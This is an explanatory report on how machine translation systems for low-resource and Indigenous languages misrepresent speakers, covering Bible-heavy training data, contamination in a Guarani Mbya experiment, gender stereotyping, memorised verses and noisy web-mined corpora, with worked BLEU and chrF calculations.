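# Cultural misrepresentation and stereotypes in machine translation of low-resource languages

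## What makes some languages hard to translate by machine, and what counts as misrepresentation?

Machine translation (MT) is the use of software to turn text in one language into another. Some MT systems are built only to translate, while others are general language models, such as Gemini or GPT, that translate when a user asks. All of them learn from existing text, but most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have very little, and much of it comes from a narrow range of sources such as scripture. A system trained on so little text makes many plain errors. It can also misrepresent the people who speak the language, for instance by attributing to them a religious idea they do not hold or by adding a gender role that is not in the original sentence.

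### Low-resource, endangered and Indigenous languages

"Low-resource" describes text. A language is low-resource when there is little digital material to train a system on, and the number of speakers is a poor guide to that. Bengali has almost 300 million speakers, yet Ghosh and Chatterjee (2024), in *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages*, class it as low-resource. Guarani Mbya, an Indigenous language of South America with about 8,000 speakers, falls under the same label. The mismatch between speakers and text shows up clearly in figures that Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, took from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training:

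| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of archived pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 |
| Tigrinya | 10 | 0.001 |
| Guarani (Paraguayan) | 6 | 0.001 |

Icelandic has nearly four times Tagalog's share with about one two-hundredth of the speakers, largely because Filipinos write so much of their web in English. (Tigrinya's figure is probably too low, since the software that identifies languages tends to miss non-Latin scripts.)

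*Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (Mager, Mager and colleagues, 2023) points out that the label "low-resource" makes sense only for a particular task, since a language can have plenty of recorded speech and almost no translated sentences. In MT, a language is commonly called low-resource if it has fewer than one million sentence pairs, the cut-off Meta adopted in its 2022 project No Language Left Behind (NLLB). Bengali is a doubtful case, since Ghosh and Chatterjee themselves mention a large volume of English–Bengali text.

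An "endangered" language is one that people may stop speaking. The UNESCO scale that Mager and colleagues reproduce runs from safe, through vulnerable (people use it only in certain settings, such as the family) and definitely endangered (no children speak it), to severely endangered (only elders do), critically endangered (the remaining speakers know it partially) and extinct. "Indigenous" describes communities whose presence in a place predates colonisation. Most Indigenous languages are endangered to some degree, but one term does not imply the other. Paraguayan Guarani is Indigenous and low-resource, but it has six million speakers and national status, and is far safer than Guarani Mbya.

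Mager and colleagues note that many small communities use their language to mark who they are, and that some have encoded secret parts of their religion in it. Large communities can feel as strongly about their languages. On 21 February 1952, students of Dhaka University led rallies to make Bengali an official language of Pakistan, and police killed some of them. The outrage led to constitutional status for Bengali, and Ghosh and Chatterjee trace the independence of Bangladesh in 1971 partly to the same movement. International Mother Language Day is held on the anniversary of the rallies. Speakers with such a history may well feel slighted by a careless translation of their language.

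### How a translation model learns

The main training material is parallel text, meaning sentences in one language paired with their translations in another. Take "The dog drank the water yesterday" and its Basque translation, "Txakurrak ura edan zuen atzo". The model receives the English sentence and predicts the Basque one word at a time, using the English and whatever Basque words come before. If x is the source sentence and y₁ to yₙ are the words of the translation, the probability of the whole translation is

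P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

(In practice the units are often fragments of words.) Training compares each prediction with the word the human translator wrote, and the penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)]

Suppose that after "Txakurrak ura" the model gives the correct next word, "edan", a probability of 0.2. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, 1.61. If adjusting the model's internal numbers raises the probability to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.69. Training repeats such adjustments over every pair in the collection. A new sentence has no human translation to follow, so the trained model picks a likely first word, adds it to the input and chooses each later word the same way.

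Few developers train a model from scratch for a small language. One option is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of text. Dhawan, Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing*, started from mBART, which had already learned from 50 languages by restoring damaged passages of text. They fine-tuned it to translate from Spanish, using 6,531 sentence pairs for Aymara, 26,032 for Guarani and 154,008 for Quechua. They also tried adding machine-made pairs to the training set, using an NLLB model to translate Spanish picture captions into Aymara and Guarani.

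The other option is to train one model on many languages at once, as Meta did with NLLB. The languages share most of the model's parameters, so patterns learned from one can help with another.

This sharing explains many of the errors. The training loss is summed over all the text, so a few thousand pairs hardly affect a total over hundreds of millions. If a word in the small language occurs only twice in training, the model has almost no direct evidence about what should surround it, and its predictions depend on patterns that lowered the loss on other text. The output then takes on patterns from larger languages. If nearly all of the small language's pairs come from one kind of text, often the Bible, the output takes on the phrasing of that text instead. The problem is worse when the source leaves out information the translation needs. A Bengali pronoun does not show whether a doctor is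 a man or a woman, but English usually needs "he" or "she", and the model tends to choose the one that fits the most common pattern in the training text.

*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's successor to NLLB, reports that translation quality shifts noticeably at about one million pairs and again at about 40,000. The team also had to correct most of its scores because every model it tested tended to produce output in the wrong language. Some languages with fewer than 1,000 pairs still translated well, and the team suspects that these closely resemble a large language. So borrowing from a bigger language works when the two are similar in the respect that matters for the sentence, but languages with similar grammar don't always have similar cultures.

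### How BLEU and chrF are computed

Most quality scores in this field compare a system's output with a human translation, called the reference. Suppose a system translates the sentence about the dog as "Txakurra ura edan zuen atzo", dropping the final -k that marks the dog as the one drinking.

BLEU counts matching runs of one, two, three and four words. Here four of the five single words match the reference, three of the four two-word runs, two of the three three-word runs and one of the two four-word runs. BLEU multiplies these shares, takes the fourth root, and applies a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference (here it is not):

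BLEU = (4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2)^¼ = 0.2^¼ ≈ 0.67

chrF does something similar with strings of one to six characters, ignoring spaces. It averages the share of the output's strings that occur in the reference (precision, P, here 0.87) and the share of the reference's strings that occur in the output (recall, R, here 0.83). It then combines the two, giving recall twice the importance:

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R) ≈ 0.84

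Researchers usually multiply both scores by 100. One missing letter then lowers BLEU by 33 points and chrF by 16. For this reason, people who work on languages with long, many-part words prefer chrF or its variant chrF++, which also counts single words and word pairs. On that scale, Dhawan and colleagues reached 44 for Guarani and 31 for Aymara with the machine-made pairs included, and 42 and 27 without them.

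Neither score measures meaning. A correct translation in different words loses points, and a slur can lower the score by as little as a harmless error of the same length.

### Mistranslation, misrepresentation and stereotype

A translation misrepresents a community when it gives a false picture of that community's beliefs, customs or way of speaking. An ordinary mistranslation gets the meaning wrong without conveying anything false about a group of people, as when a system translates "bank" in a sentence about a river as the place that keeps money.

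A stereotype is a fixed, general idea about a group that a person or system applies to individuals without evidence. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from English to Czech, which is not a low-resource language: "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" as "sestry", a word for female nurses, although the sentence makes clear that the nurses are men.

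One such sentence is weak evidence of a stereotype, though. A system that got gender wrong at random would turn some male nurses female and some female nurses male, which would show only that it handles gender badly. Errors reveal a stereotype when they lean in one direction over many sentences. Cultural misrepresentation, however, can occur in a single sentence, because one wrong word for a sacred object can misstate a belief.

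Representational harm comes from portraying a group falsely, demeaningly or not at all. Ghosh and Chatterjee describe two ways translation can cause it, stereotyping and underrepresentation, and they imagine a Bengali novel whose heroine, a doctor, becomes a man in the English translation. The term does not indicate how severe the harm is. A mistranslated dosage on a medicine label could kill someone, but it is not representational harm because it does not misrepresent a group.

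Ghosh and Chatterjee go further and argue that such errors are not simple mistakes. They interpret forcing a language with gender-neutral pronouns into "he" and "she" as continuing a colonial habit of fitting other peoples into European categories. They also claim that faulty translations end up on the web and become training data, which entrenches the errors. Their chapter offers no new measurements to support either claim. Even if all these errors come from too little text or the wrong text, that would not refute their argument, because errors with a purely statistical cause can still affect the same people every time.

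### Coverage and quality in 2026

*Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) reports that Google Translate handles almost 250 languages and that more than a billion people ask Google for translation help each month. Google added 110 of those languages in a single expansion in 2024. Some belong to small Indigenous communities, and a few have almost no native speakers left. Meta's NLLB covers about 200 languages. Its successor, Omnilingual MT, translates from about 1,600 languages and into about 1,200.

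Those last numbers need care, because the claim behind them is only "non-trivial performance". When Alastruey and colleagues asked for more, namely that the core meaning survive in most sentences, they estimated that about 440 languages pass when the target is English. About 130 reach a level they call good. Both estimates rest on automatic scores for Bible verses. Their chrF++ results on a broader benchmark (a fixed set of test sentences), for the largest Omnilingual MT model, fall steadily with the supply of parallel text:

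| Sentence pairs available | From the language into English | From English into the language |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 million | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| 1 million to 50 million | 53.5 | 45.8 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 38.7 | 30.8 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 27.6 | 18.8 |
| Under 1,000 | 21.6 | 12.6 |

Scores in different languages are not strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a drop this large. At every level, the model also translates into small languages less well than out of them. Human judges were less harsh than the table might suggest, giving Omnilingual MT an average of 2.99 on a five-point scale for translation from better-resourced into low-resource languages, against 1.61 for the strongest rival systems.

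General language models also translate less well for low-resource languages. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then compared the two English versions. Quality correlated strongly with a language's share of web text (0.86, with the share on a logarithmic scale), although the gap has been narrowing with successive model releases. Because the same model translates in both directions, the method can miss errors in the intermediate translation. The test also leaves out languages without a settled written standard, such as Kurdish. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) used a similar design on longer passages. On a 100-point scale where 80 is the usual threshold for a usable translation, the leading open models scored above 88 on high-resource languages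 and below 50 on low-resource ones.

Averages hide how widely translation quality now varies among low-resource languages. Bengali is close to the top. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), a native speaker rated 300 Bengali translations by Gemini 3 Pro and found 73% perfect, 27% good and none bad. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), native speakers of these two West African languages rated versions of Claude, Gemini and the now old GPT-4o on a scale of one to five. Scores ranged from 3.4 to 4.5 for Hausa and from 1.0 to 2.2 for Fongbe, whose translations the study calls essentially unusable. The raters scored cultural fit separately, and those scores rose and fell with the others.

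A language is sometimes hard to translate by machine because the model was not trained on it. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) compares systems that translate from English into Indian languages, using chrF++, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Google's TranslateGemma, a translation model with 27 billion parameters, scored 42.6 on Bengali, 16.4 on Santali and 1.7 on Bodo, where its output had almost no overlap with the reference. IndicTrans2, a specialised model with about 1 billion parameters, scored 44.0 on Bodo.

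Even the best models still fail on many hard sentences. The benchmark that Zouhar and colleagues built has 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Contributors chose them because most systems failed on them, so the results are weak evidence of everyday quality. On a subset of 911, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed roughly 40%, GPT-5.6 Sol about a third and Google Translate under 4%. The researchers then gave the models the rule used to check each sentence, such as that "babka" here means a pastry, and the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%, though some of those rules nearly state the answer. When the models had to write their own rules before translating, the rate reached only 13%. They could usually produce the right translation once told what to watch for, but they seldom spotted the difficulty themselves.

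## What happens when most of the training text is the Bible?

For many small languages, the longest translated text is the Bible. It has about 800,000 words in English, according to *Relationship of the language distance to English ability of a country* (2022), and its numbered verses let a program pair two translations automatically. Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, adds that it exists in more than 2,000 languages, that its translators take great care, and that it is often online and free to use. *Massively Multilingual Text Translation For Low-Resource Languages* (2024) uses the Bible partly because most other widely translated books raise copyright problems.

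These advantages are smaller than they look. Recent translations into small languages can be under copyright too, as Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025) found with a Bible in Guinea-Bissau Creole, in *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, trained translation models on magazines of the Jehovah's Witnesses until lawyers advised in 2023 that this breached copyright. The Jehovah's Witnesses then refused its request for permission. Verse numbers are not fully reliable either. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) reports that some sentences in Bibles in Yupik, a group of languages of Alaska and Siberia, run across verse boundaries, so that a name appears in one verse in English and in the next in Yupik. The researchers also could not be sure their English Bible was the version the Yupik translators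 had used.

Researchers keep using the Bible because they often have little else. Hutchinson sampled 88 papers that mention it from the main archive of language-technology research. Of these, 23% dealt with machine translation and 48% with at least one Indigenous language. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* (2026) describes a translation system for a language of north-east India, trained mainly on Bible verses. Scripture also gets into collections that weren't meant to be built from it. The MADLAD-400 team checked an early version of its large web-text collection, covering 498 languages, and found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of them.

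### Why many people object

Missionaries brought the Bible to many Indigenous peoples to replace their religion, often with the backing of a colonial government. *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data* (Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues, 2024) quotes Ogden, a California Indian writer, who names the bottle and the Bible as two tools of genocide that colonisers forced on Native people. The paper adds that non-specialists produced some of the Brazilian translations, which contain linguistic errors, and that the linguist Franchetto connects these translations with "orthographies of domination", writing systems that outsiders imposed.

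Hutchinson cites a broader argument by the Kenyan legal scholar Makau Mutua that a campaign to replace Indigenous religion amounts to cultural genocide, because that religion runs through dances, stories and marriage customs. Mutua also says the competition between religions was never fair, since some missionaries gave schooling and health care only to people who converted. Hutchinson thinks the word "genocide" fits some cases and may be too strong for others. The Anindilyakwa people of northern Australia, for example, reinterpreted the missionaries' Christianity in their own way, and some communities have used Bible translations to keep their languages alive.

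Domingues and colleagues call the Bible "culturally toxic" as training text for these languages, but they avoid calling it toxic in general because many Indigenous people are Christians. Believers might also object to using a sacred text as training data. Christian ethicists told Meta that most Christians would not mind this use of the New Testament, but views may differ for other scriptures. Many Muslims consider any translation of the Quran problematic, and Hutchinson found that none of the sampled papers that test translation systems on its verses discuss the ethics of doing so.

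### The Guarani Mbya experiment

Domingues and colleagues studied how much training on scripture improves a translation model and how much scripture shows up in its output. They started from WMT19, a German-to-English model with 315 million parameters, trained on about 28 million translated sentence pairs and more than 500 million machine-generated ones. WMT19 had not been trained on Guarani Mbya, but it could already produce English, and on such small amounts of text it did better than two multilingual models the team tried.

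The team fine-tuned WMT19 on two collections. One was the New Testament in Guarani Mbya and English, with 6,340 verses for training and the 970 verses of Matthew's gospel for testing. The other contained 3,155 pairs of everyday sentences from traditional stories, teaching texts and a dictionary, plus 300 for testing. Most of these existed only in Guarani Mbya and Portuguese, so a commercial translation service supplied the English. The team also had the New Testament in 38 other Indigenous languages, and it tried the material in several orders:

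| Text used for fine-tuning | BLEU, everyday sentences | chrF, everyday sentences | BLEU, Matthew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Guarani Mbya verses | 7 | 20 | 24 |
| Verses in 10 related languages | 4 | 17 | 11 |
| Verses in all 39 languages | 6 | 19 | 16 |
| Dictionary and stories | 11 | 25 | 3 |
| Guarani Mbya verses, then dictionary and stories | 15 | 32 | 11 |
| Verses in 10 languages, then dictionary and stories | 14 | 29 | 7 |
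| Verses in 39 languages, then dictionary and stories | 15 | 31 | 8 |
| Guarani Mbya verses, dictionary and stories together | 15 | 32 | 28 |

On everyday sentences, training on the dictionary and stories worked better than training on the Bible, even with half as many pairs. The 39-language collection did not help at all, though it has 25 times as many verses as the Guarani Mbya New Testament. But training on scripture and everyday text together worked clearly better than training on everyday text alone. The model probably learned common words and grammar from the verses, and what ordinary English sentences look like from the everyday pairs.

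The gain from scripture looks smaller when compared with the gain from everyday text in the same experiment. When the team cut the dictionary and stories to 500, 1,000 and 1,500 pairs, BLEU on everyday sentences was 6, 7 and 8 respectively. So about 1,000 everyday pairs helped as much as 6,340 verses. If the score kept rising at that rate, roughly 2,000 more everyday pairs would raise it from 11 to 15 without any scripture.

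Results for other languages are similar. Rowe and colleagues trained models to translate between Guinea-Bissau Creole and English or Portuguese, using about 36,000 passages from the Bible and a Jehovah's Witnesses magazine. The models averaged a BLEU score of 4.23 on everyday sentences. Adding 300 to 600 sentences from a dictionary, repeated several times in some runs, raised the average by 4.0 to 6.7 points. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) reports that for three African languages, fine-tuning a large multilingual model on 2,500 pairs of news sentences gave better news translations than training a smaller model from scratch with much more religious text added. The problem also affects simpler tools. In *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2024) trained software on Bible text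 to tell seven Brazilian languages apart. Its accuracy on other kinds of text ranged from 37.3% to 91.7%.

A few points of BLEU may not matter to a user, though. Rowe and colleagues asked a native speaker to rate translations from before and after they added 600 dictionary sentences, and the ratings hardly changed. They suspect that both sets of translations were too poor for the improvement to show. The Guarani Mbya translator scored only slightly higher than theirs, so its gain from 11 to 15 BLEU may be just as hard to notice.

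### How much of the output is biblical?

Contamination is when wording from one kind of training text appears in translations of unrelated sentences. Nearly all the translations from the model trained only on Bible verses were contaminated. It translated "long ago there lived a giant" as "there were two men in the crowd", and "is your father at home?" as "but what do you want me to do for you". Domingues and colleagues printed 15 of its translations and marked biblical language in every one.

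They then checked the model trained on both kinds of text, which had the best scores. They read all 300 of its translations of everyday sentences, looking for words such as "God" and "disciples" and sometimes searching the web for suspicious phrases. They found possible biblical wording in 14 translations (4.7%). Two were obvious because they contained the name Jesus. One was "he killed three of the jesus", where the reference has "he killed three tapirs". The other turned a remark about someone laughing at Guarani into one about a hat "that would belong to jesus".

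Some of the other 12 are also convincing. In one story a man seems to open a door in a rock cliff, and in the translation a stone comes out of a tomb. A question about wetting the bed becomes one about untying the strap of someone's sandals, which is what John the Baptist says he is unworthy to do for Jesus. An English reader who saw several of these translations in a collection of Guarani stories could easily conclude that the stories were Christian.

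The problem does not show up in the automatic scores. The sentence about the tapirs has a BLEU of 24 and a chrF of 61, compared with averages of 15 and 32 for the whole test. By either measure it is one of the model's better translations, because most of the words are right.

The 4.7% figure is much less certain than the existence of the problem. The researchers judged the translations themselves, knowing that the model had learned from the Bible. Some of the 14 cases are weak, such as "a bagel of dust" and "the dove dove". "If i die, i die" resembles a line from the Book of Esther, but Esther is in the Old Testament and the fine-tuning text included only the New. Another supposed case is "small tree with adjective subordinate prayer". The Portuguese term for a relative clause is "oração subordinada adjetiva", and "oração" can mean either "clause" or "prayer". The translation service most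 likely misread a grammatical note in the dictionary, in which case the word "prayer" came from the supposedly clean text.

Domingues and colleagues also did not report how many of the 300 sentences they would have marked if the model had never seen the Bible, so there is no baseline for their figure. The dictionary-only model produced "has a lot of faith in him" for a phrase about lower and higher people, and they did not mark that as biblical. They may also have missed some biblical influence. For "he grabbed him by his arm", the combined model wrote "then he took hold of the indian in the sky". The Bible-only model had someone going up to heaven at the same point, so the sky may well come from scripture.

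If only the two obvious cases count, the rate is 0.7%, but with a sample of 300 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.4%. Even 0.1% would matter in a translator people used every day. Whether a different training order would help is also unclear. The model trained on the verses first and the everyday text afterwards did equally well on everyday sentences, and its BLEU on Matthew fell from 24 to 11, so it had apparently lost much of its biblical phrasing. It might contaminate less, but the team published a count only for the model trained on everything together.

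The experiment covered translation into English only. In the other direction, the biblical wording would appear in the community's own language. *From Priest to Doctor* (Marashian, Rice and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Maltese, which it treated as a low-resource language by using only the Bible, a dictionary and some English text. A model that had learned its Maltese from the Bible was given the English sentence "if the other eye medicine is an eye ointment it should be used last". Google Translate turned the model's Maltese back into English as "if the other woman is someone else, she should be punished in the end".

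That example is partly misleading. The Maltese does mention a woman ("il-mara"), but the verb seems to mean "be given", so Google Translate probably added the punishment. The English version of a second system's output has "virgin" where the Maltese has "żejt" (oil). The Bible-trained models did turn a medicine into a woman, which is a serious error in a medical text, but the English versions make their output look more hostile to women than it was. Nobody seems to have counted cases of contamination in translations into an Indigenous language, and only people who read the language well could do so.

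### Verses learned by heart

A translation model can also reproduce whole verses. Cavalin, Domingues and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing Rogue Memorization in Many-to-One Multilingual Translators of Extremely-Low-Resource Languages*, fine-tuned WMT19 and mBART50 to translate the New Testament into English from 39 Brazilian Indigenous languages. Models trained on one language each and models trained on all 39 had similar average scores. But when the team tested the 39-language models on verses from the training text, the results fell into two groups, one of which consisted of perfect translations. The models had memorized some of the English verses and were reproducing them.

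This happens because each English verse was the correct answer for as many as 39 source sentences. A model that recognises the verse from a few clues can give every following English word a probability close to 1, which cuts the penalty described in the previous section almost to zero for all those sentences. Learning the grammar of 39 languages is far harder and reduces the penalty no further. Cavalin and colleagues reduced the effect by rephrasing the English so that the languages no longer shared identical answers.

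This does not explain the sentence about the tapirs. No verse resembles it, and the combined Guarani Mbya model was trained on each English verse paired with only one Indigenous language. Memorised verses matter more for testing. Matthew tells many of the same stories as Mark and Luke, often in nearly the same words, so a model trained on Mark and Luke can do well on parts of Matthew by recalling them. Pinhanez and colleagues knew of the overlap and accepted it because practical training sets also contain similar sentences. This is reasonable for comparing two models, but the resulting scores are a poor guide to how well either would translate a conversation. The same doubt applies to the estimates of how many languages Omnilingual MT handles well, which also rely on Bible verses.

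### Why Meta found so little bias in speech recognition

In 2023 Meta published a more reassuring result for speech recognition, which turns recorded speech into text in the same language. Meta had trained its models on recordings of people reading the New Testament. To check whether this gave the models a religious slant, Meta compared them in 51 languages with models trained on recordings of people reading Wikipedia articles. Both sets of models transcribed the same Wikipedia recordings.

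Meta had no speakers for most of these languages, so it used word frequency to identify suspect words. A word counted as biased if it was at least twice as common in the New Testament recordings as in ordinary web text. These words made up a slightly larger share of the Bible-trained models' output, by 0.7 percentage points on average.

The method is crude and flags many ordinary words. The English list included "you", "that" and "they", and a Mongolian speaker told Meta that most of the flagged Mongolian words were ordinary vocabulary. In Persian only two flagged words were religious, "Jesus" and a word for spirit or ghost. The Bible-trained model used them four times, and the other model never did. Counting single words also misses phrases, so a translation such as "once again he washed his feet", one of the 14 from Guarani Mbya, might be missed. Hutchinson complains that Meta gave few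 details and compared its models only with a dataset based on English Wikipedia. Still, Meta did compare its models with others that had not been trained on scripture, and the Guarani Mbya count has no such comparison.

The two results can both be right, because the tasks are different. A speech recogniser has a recording of every word it must write. If someone says "tapir", the sounds rule out "Jesus" even if "tapir" hardly ever appeared in the training data. A translation model that hasn't learned the Guarani word for tapir has no such check. The rest of the sentence indicates that someone killed three of something, and the model has to guess what. About two-thirds of the sentence pairs used to train it on Guarani Mbya came from the New Testament, so the guess can easily be a biblical word. The model also translated Guarani Mbya poorly in general, so it had to guess often. Meta's result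 is therefore encouraging for speech recognition but only weak evidence about translation.

### Translators without scripture

Not everyone who works on these languages worries about using scripture. *The eBible Corpus* (Åkerman, Baines and colleagues, 2023) collects Bible text to help translate the Bible into more languages, and biblical wording is what users want for that purpose. Several of the researchers are from SIL International, a US Bible translation organisation. For everyday translation, the main argument for scripture is that it improves a translation system when a community has almost no other text. The evidence supports this, but also suggests that a modest number of everyday sentences can serve the same purpose. Rowe and colleagues think it is feasible to collect a few hundred for many languages. A couple of thousand may be too many for a language whose last speakers are elderly.

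People object to training on Bible translations for two reasons, and better engineering can address only one of them. Some object because the output may be offensive or misleading, and a low enough rate of contamination should satisfy them. Others object to where the text came from. Hutchinson, for instance, asks whether using these translations makes researchers complicit in the missionary projects that produced them. Reducing the contamination rate from 4.7% to zero would not resolve that objection.

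Domingues and colleagues address the first kind of objection with advice that depends on who will use the translator. If a community urgently needs one, they would offer the combined model to members who understand the risk, and would monitor how it behaves. For the general public, and especially for non-Indigenous users, they recommend the weaker dictionary-only model. This makes sense because, unlike someone who reads only the English, a Guarani speaker can see at once that a sentence about tapirs should not mention Jesus.

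In a later study, *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages*, Gonçalves, Cavalin and Pinhanez (2025) deliberately left out scripture and fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter NLLB model on 3,319 pairs from the same stories, teaching texts and dictionary. NLLB had already been trained on Paraguayan Guarani, a close relative of Guarani Mbya. Fine-tuning raised its chrF from 16 to 40 when translating Guarani Mbya into Portuguese, and from 18 to 43 in the other direction. The earlier team's best model reached 32. The results are not directly comparable, because the test sentences and the target language were different, but they suggest that a better starting model can make up for the missing verses.

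The newer translator may still reflect religious influence. Meta's speech researchers list NLLB among the translation projects that used Bible data, so the model may have been trained on plenty of scripture before fine-tuning began. SIL International hosts the Guarani dictionary in its online archive, so even the everyday sentences are less independent of missionary work than they appear. Gonçalves and colleagues used only automatic scores and did not check the output for biblical wording.

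## Does collecting more text from the web remove the bias?

More web text tends to improve average translation quality, and text from many different pages should reduce the influence of the Bible. The web is also the only place where developers can find millions of sentences, and Meta searched it for parallel text for NLLB. But the software that collects this text makes far more mistakes with small languages, and even the correctly collected text mentions men much more often than women.

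Adding more text of the same kind does not remove the bias. If nine in ten sentences about doctors describe men, ten times as much of the same kind of text will have the same ratio, and the model will be trained on more examples of the same pattern. More text corrects a bias only if it comes from sources with different proportions.

### How software finds translations on the web

The usual starting point is Common Crawl. *CCMatrix* (2019) describes a procedure in which software first deletes repeated paragraphs, which can make up 70% of the archive. The software then labels the language of each page and removes pages whose wording is too unlike Wikipedia's. A model turns each remaining sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, whatever their language. A program can then look for an English sentence and an Amharic one whose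 lists nearly match.

The measure of the match is the cosine, written cos(x, y), which is close to 1 for nearly identical lists. Some sentences are fairly close to almost everything, though, so a fixed cut-off works badly. *Bitext Mining Using Distilled Sentence Representations for Low-Resource Languages* (2022), which describes the embedding models behind NLLB, therefore compares each match with its rivals. One version of the score is

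score(x, y) = cos(x, y) / (average cosine of x and y with their k nearest neighbours in the other language)

If two sentences have a cosine of 0.80 but their neighbours average 0.78, the pair scores 1.03. A pair with a cosine of 0.70 whose neighbours average only 0.50 scores 1.40, so the program ranks it higher.

Language labels are unreliable for small languages because those languages are so rare online. Suppose an archive holds a billion English sentences and 50,000 in some small language. If the software mislabels one English sentence in 10,000 as the small language, it adds 100,000 English sentences to that language's collection, twice the number of genuine ones. In *No Language Left Behind* (2022), Meta's language identifier scored about 96 out of 100 on clean test sentences but 79 on a deliberately difficult set from the web. Pinhanez and colleagues found that identifiers trained on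 the Bible are also unreliable on other text, so a search for more varied text may return more scripture.

Matching also goes wrong when two sentences have the same form but different content. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) found the English sentence "The prime minister of the UK is Boris Johnson" paired with a Dutch one that names Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. The pair came from a collection built from Wikipedia, where articles on the same subject in two languages are often not translations of each other. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that such pairs teach a model to swap one country's facts for another's, but did not test this.

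### What people found when they read the text

Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to read samples of about 100 lines from 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. In 87 of the collections, fewer than half the lines were usable, and in 15 none were. Much of the supposed Hawaiian in one dataset was Twi, a language of Ghana. Developers had overlooked the problem partly because the languages with the most text dominate the averages. In CCAligned, which pairs whole web pages, 54% of sentences were usable when each language counted in proportion to its amount of text, but only 29% when all languages counted equally.

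Filtering the text afterwards with a better language identifier raised the share of genuine Oromo in CCAligned from 2% to 33%, but it cut the collection from 22,000 sentences to about 1,000 and lost half of the genuine Oromo sentences.

Some newer collections are cleaner. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), speakers of 23 languages read samples of web pages and found little text in the wrong language, except that most of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian and the Asturian often contained Spanish. The data for other languages is still poor. NLLB lists 8.7 million sentence pairs for English and Lombard, a language of northern Italy and Switzerland whose 3.5 million speakers mostly use it in conversation. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, had a native speaker read 100 of those pairs, and only one was usable. Because the sample was small, the true share could be as high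 as about 5%. Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer*, used software to estimate that 21% of the text labelled Luxembourgish in NLLB, and 99% in CCMatrix, is in another language.

The usable text may not be very varied either. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* reports that 32% of the 50 English–Fongbe pairs it examined from NLLB were religious. One of the other pairs matched an English remark about demand with Chinese in Roman letters instead of Fongbe. The paper's example of a high-quality pair was about the cities of Gilead, a region in the Bible.

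Some web text is machine-translated. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) found that such text is especially common in lower-resource languages and is often of poor quality. This lends some support to Ghosh and Chatterjee's claim that faulty translations become training data, but does not show that gender errors in particular build up that way.

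Careful selection by people solves the problem of quality but does not always make a collection balanced. In one hand-made Lombard collection, almost every sentence pair that Signoroni and Rychlý's annotator read was correct, yet their software assigned none of the Lombard sentences to an Eastern spelling system. A system trained on that collection would probably give speakers from Brescia or Bergamo a variety of Lombard that is not their own.

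Developers still have a good reason to keep noisy text. For *Quality Beyond A Glance*, van Noord, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues (2025) had professional annotators read samples of four collections in eleven European languages. They judged 64% of the pairs in the cleanest collection reasonable translations, against 38% in CCMatrix. But CCMatrix was by far the largest, and models trained on all of it scored best in seven of the eight languages it covered. The scores came from COMET, a model that imitates human ratings. When the team cut the collections to equal size, models trained on the cleanest one usually did as well or better. So a large amount of mediocre text can beat a small amount of good text, at least where a third of it is sound. The same can't be assumed of a collection like NLLB's Lombard, where 1% of the pairs are usable. COMET also gives little idea of how the text portrays people.

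### What the text is about in three African languages

Nigatu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *Evaluating Machine Translation Datasets for Low-Web Data Languages*, which covers Amharic, Tigrinya and Afan Oromo, three languages of the Horn of Africa. They examined NLLB, which has 16.14 million sentence pairs with English for Amharic, 3.23 million for Afan Oromo and 1.39 million for Tigrinya. They also examined three benchmarks of about 2,000 sentences per language: FLORES, HornMT and MAFAND. Professional translators produced FLORES from English Wikipedia. MAFAND contains news sentences and covers only Amharic of the three languages.

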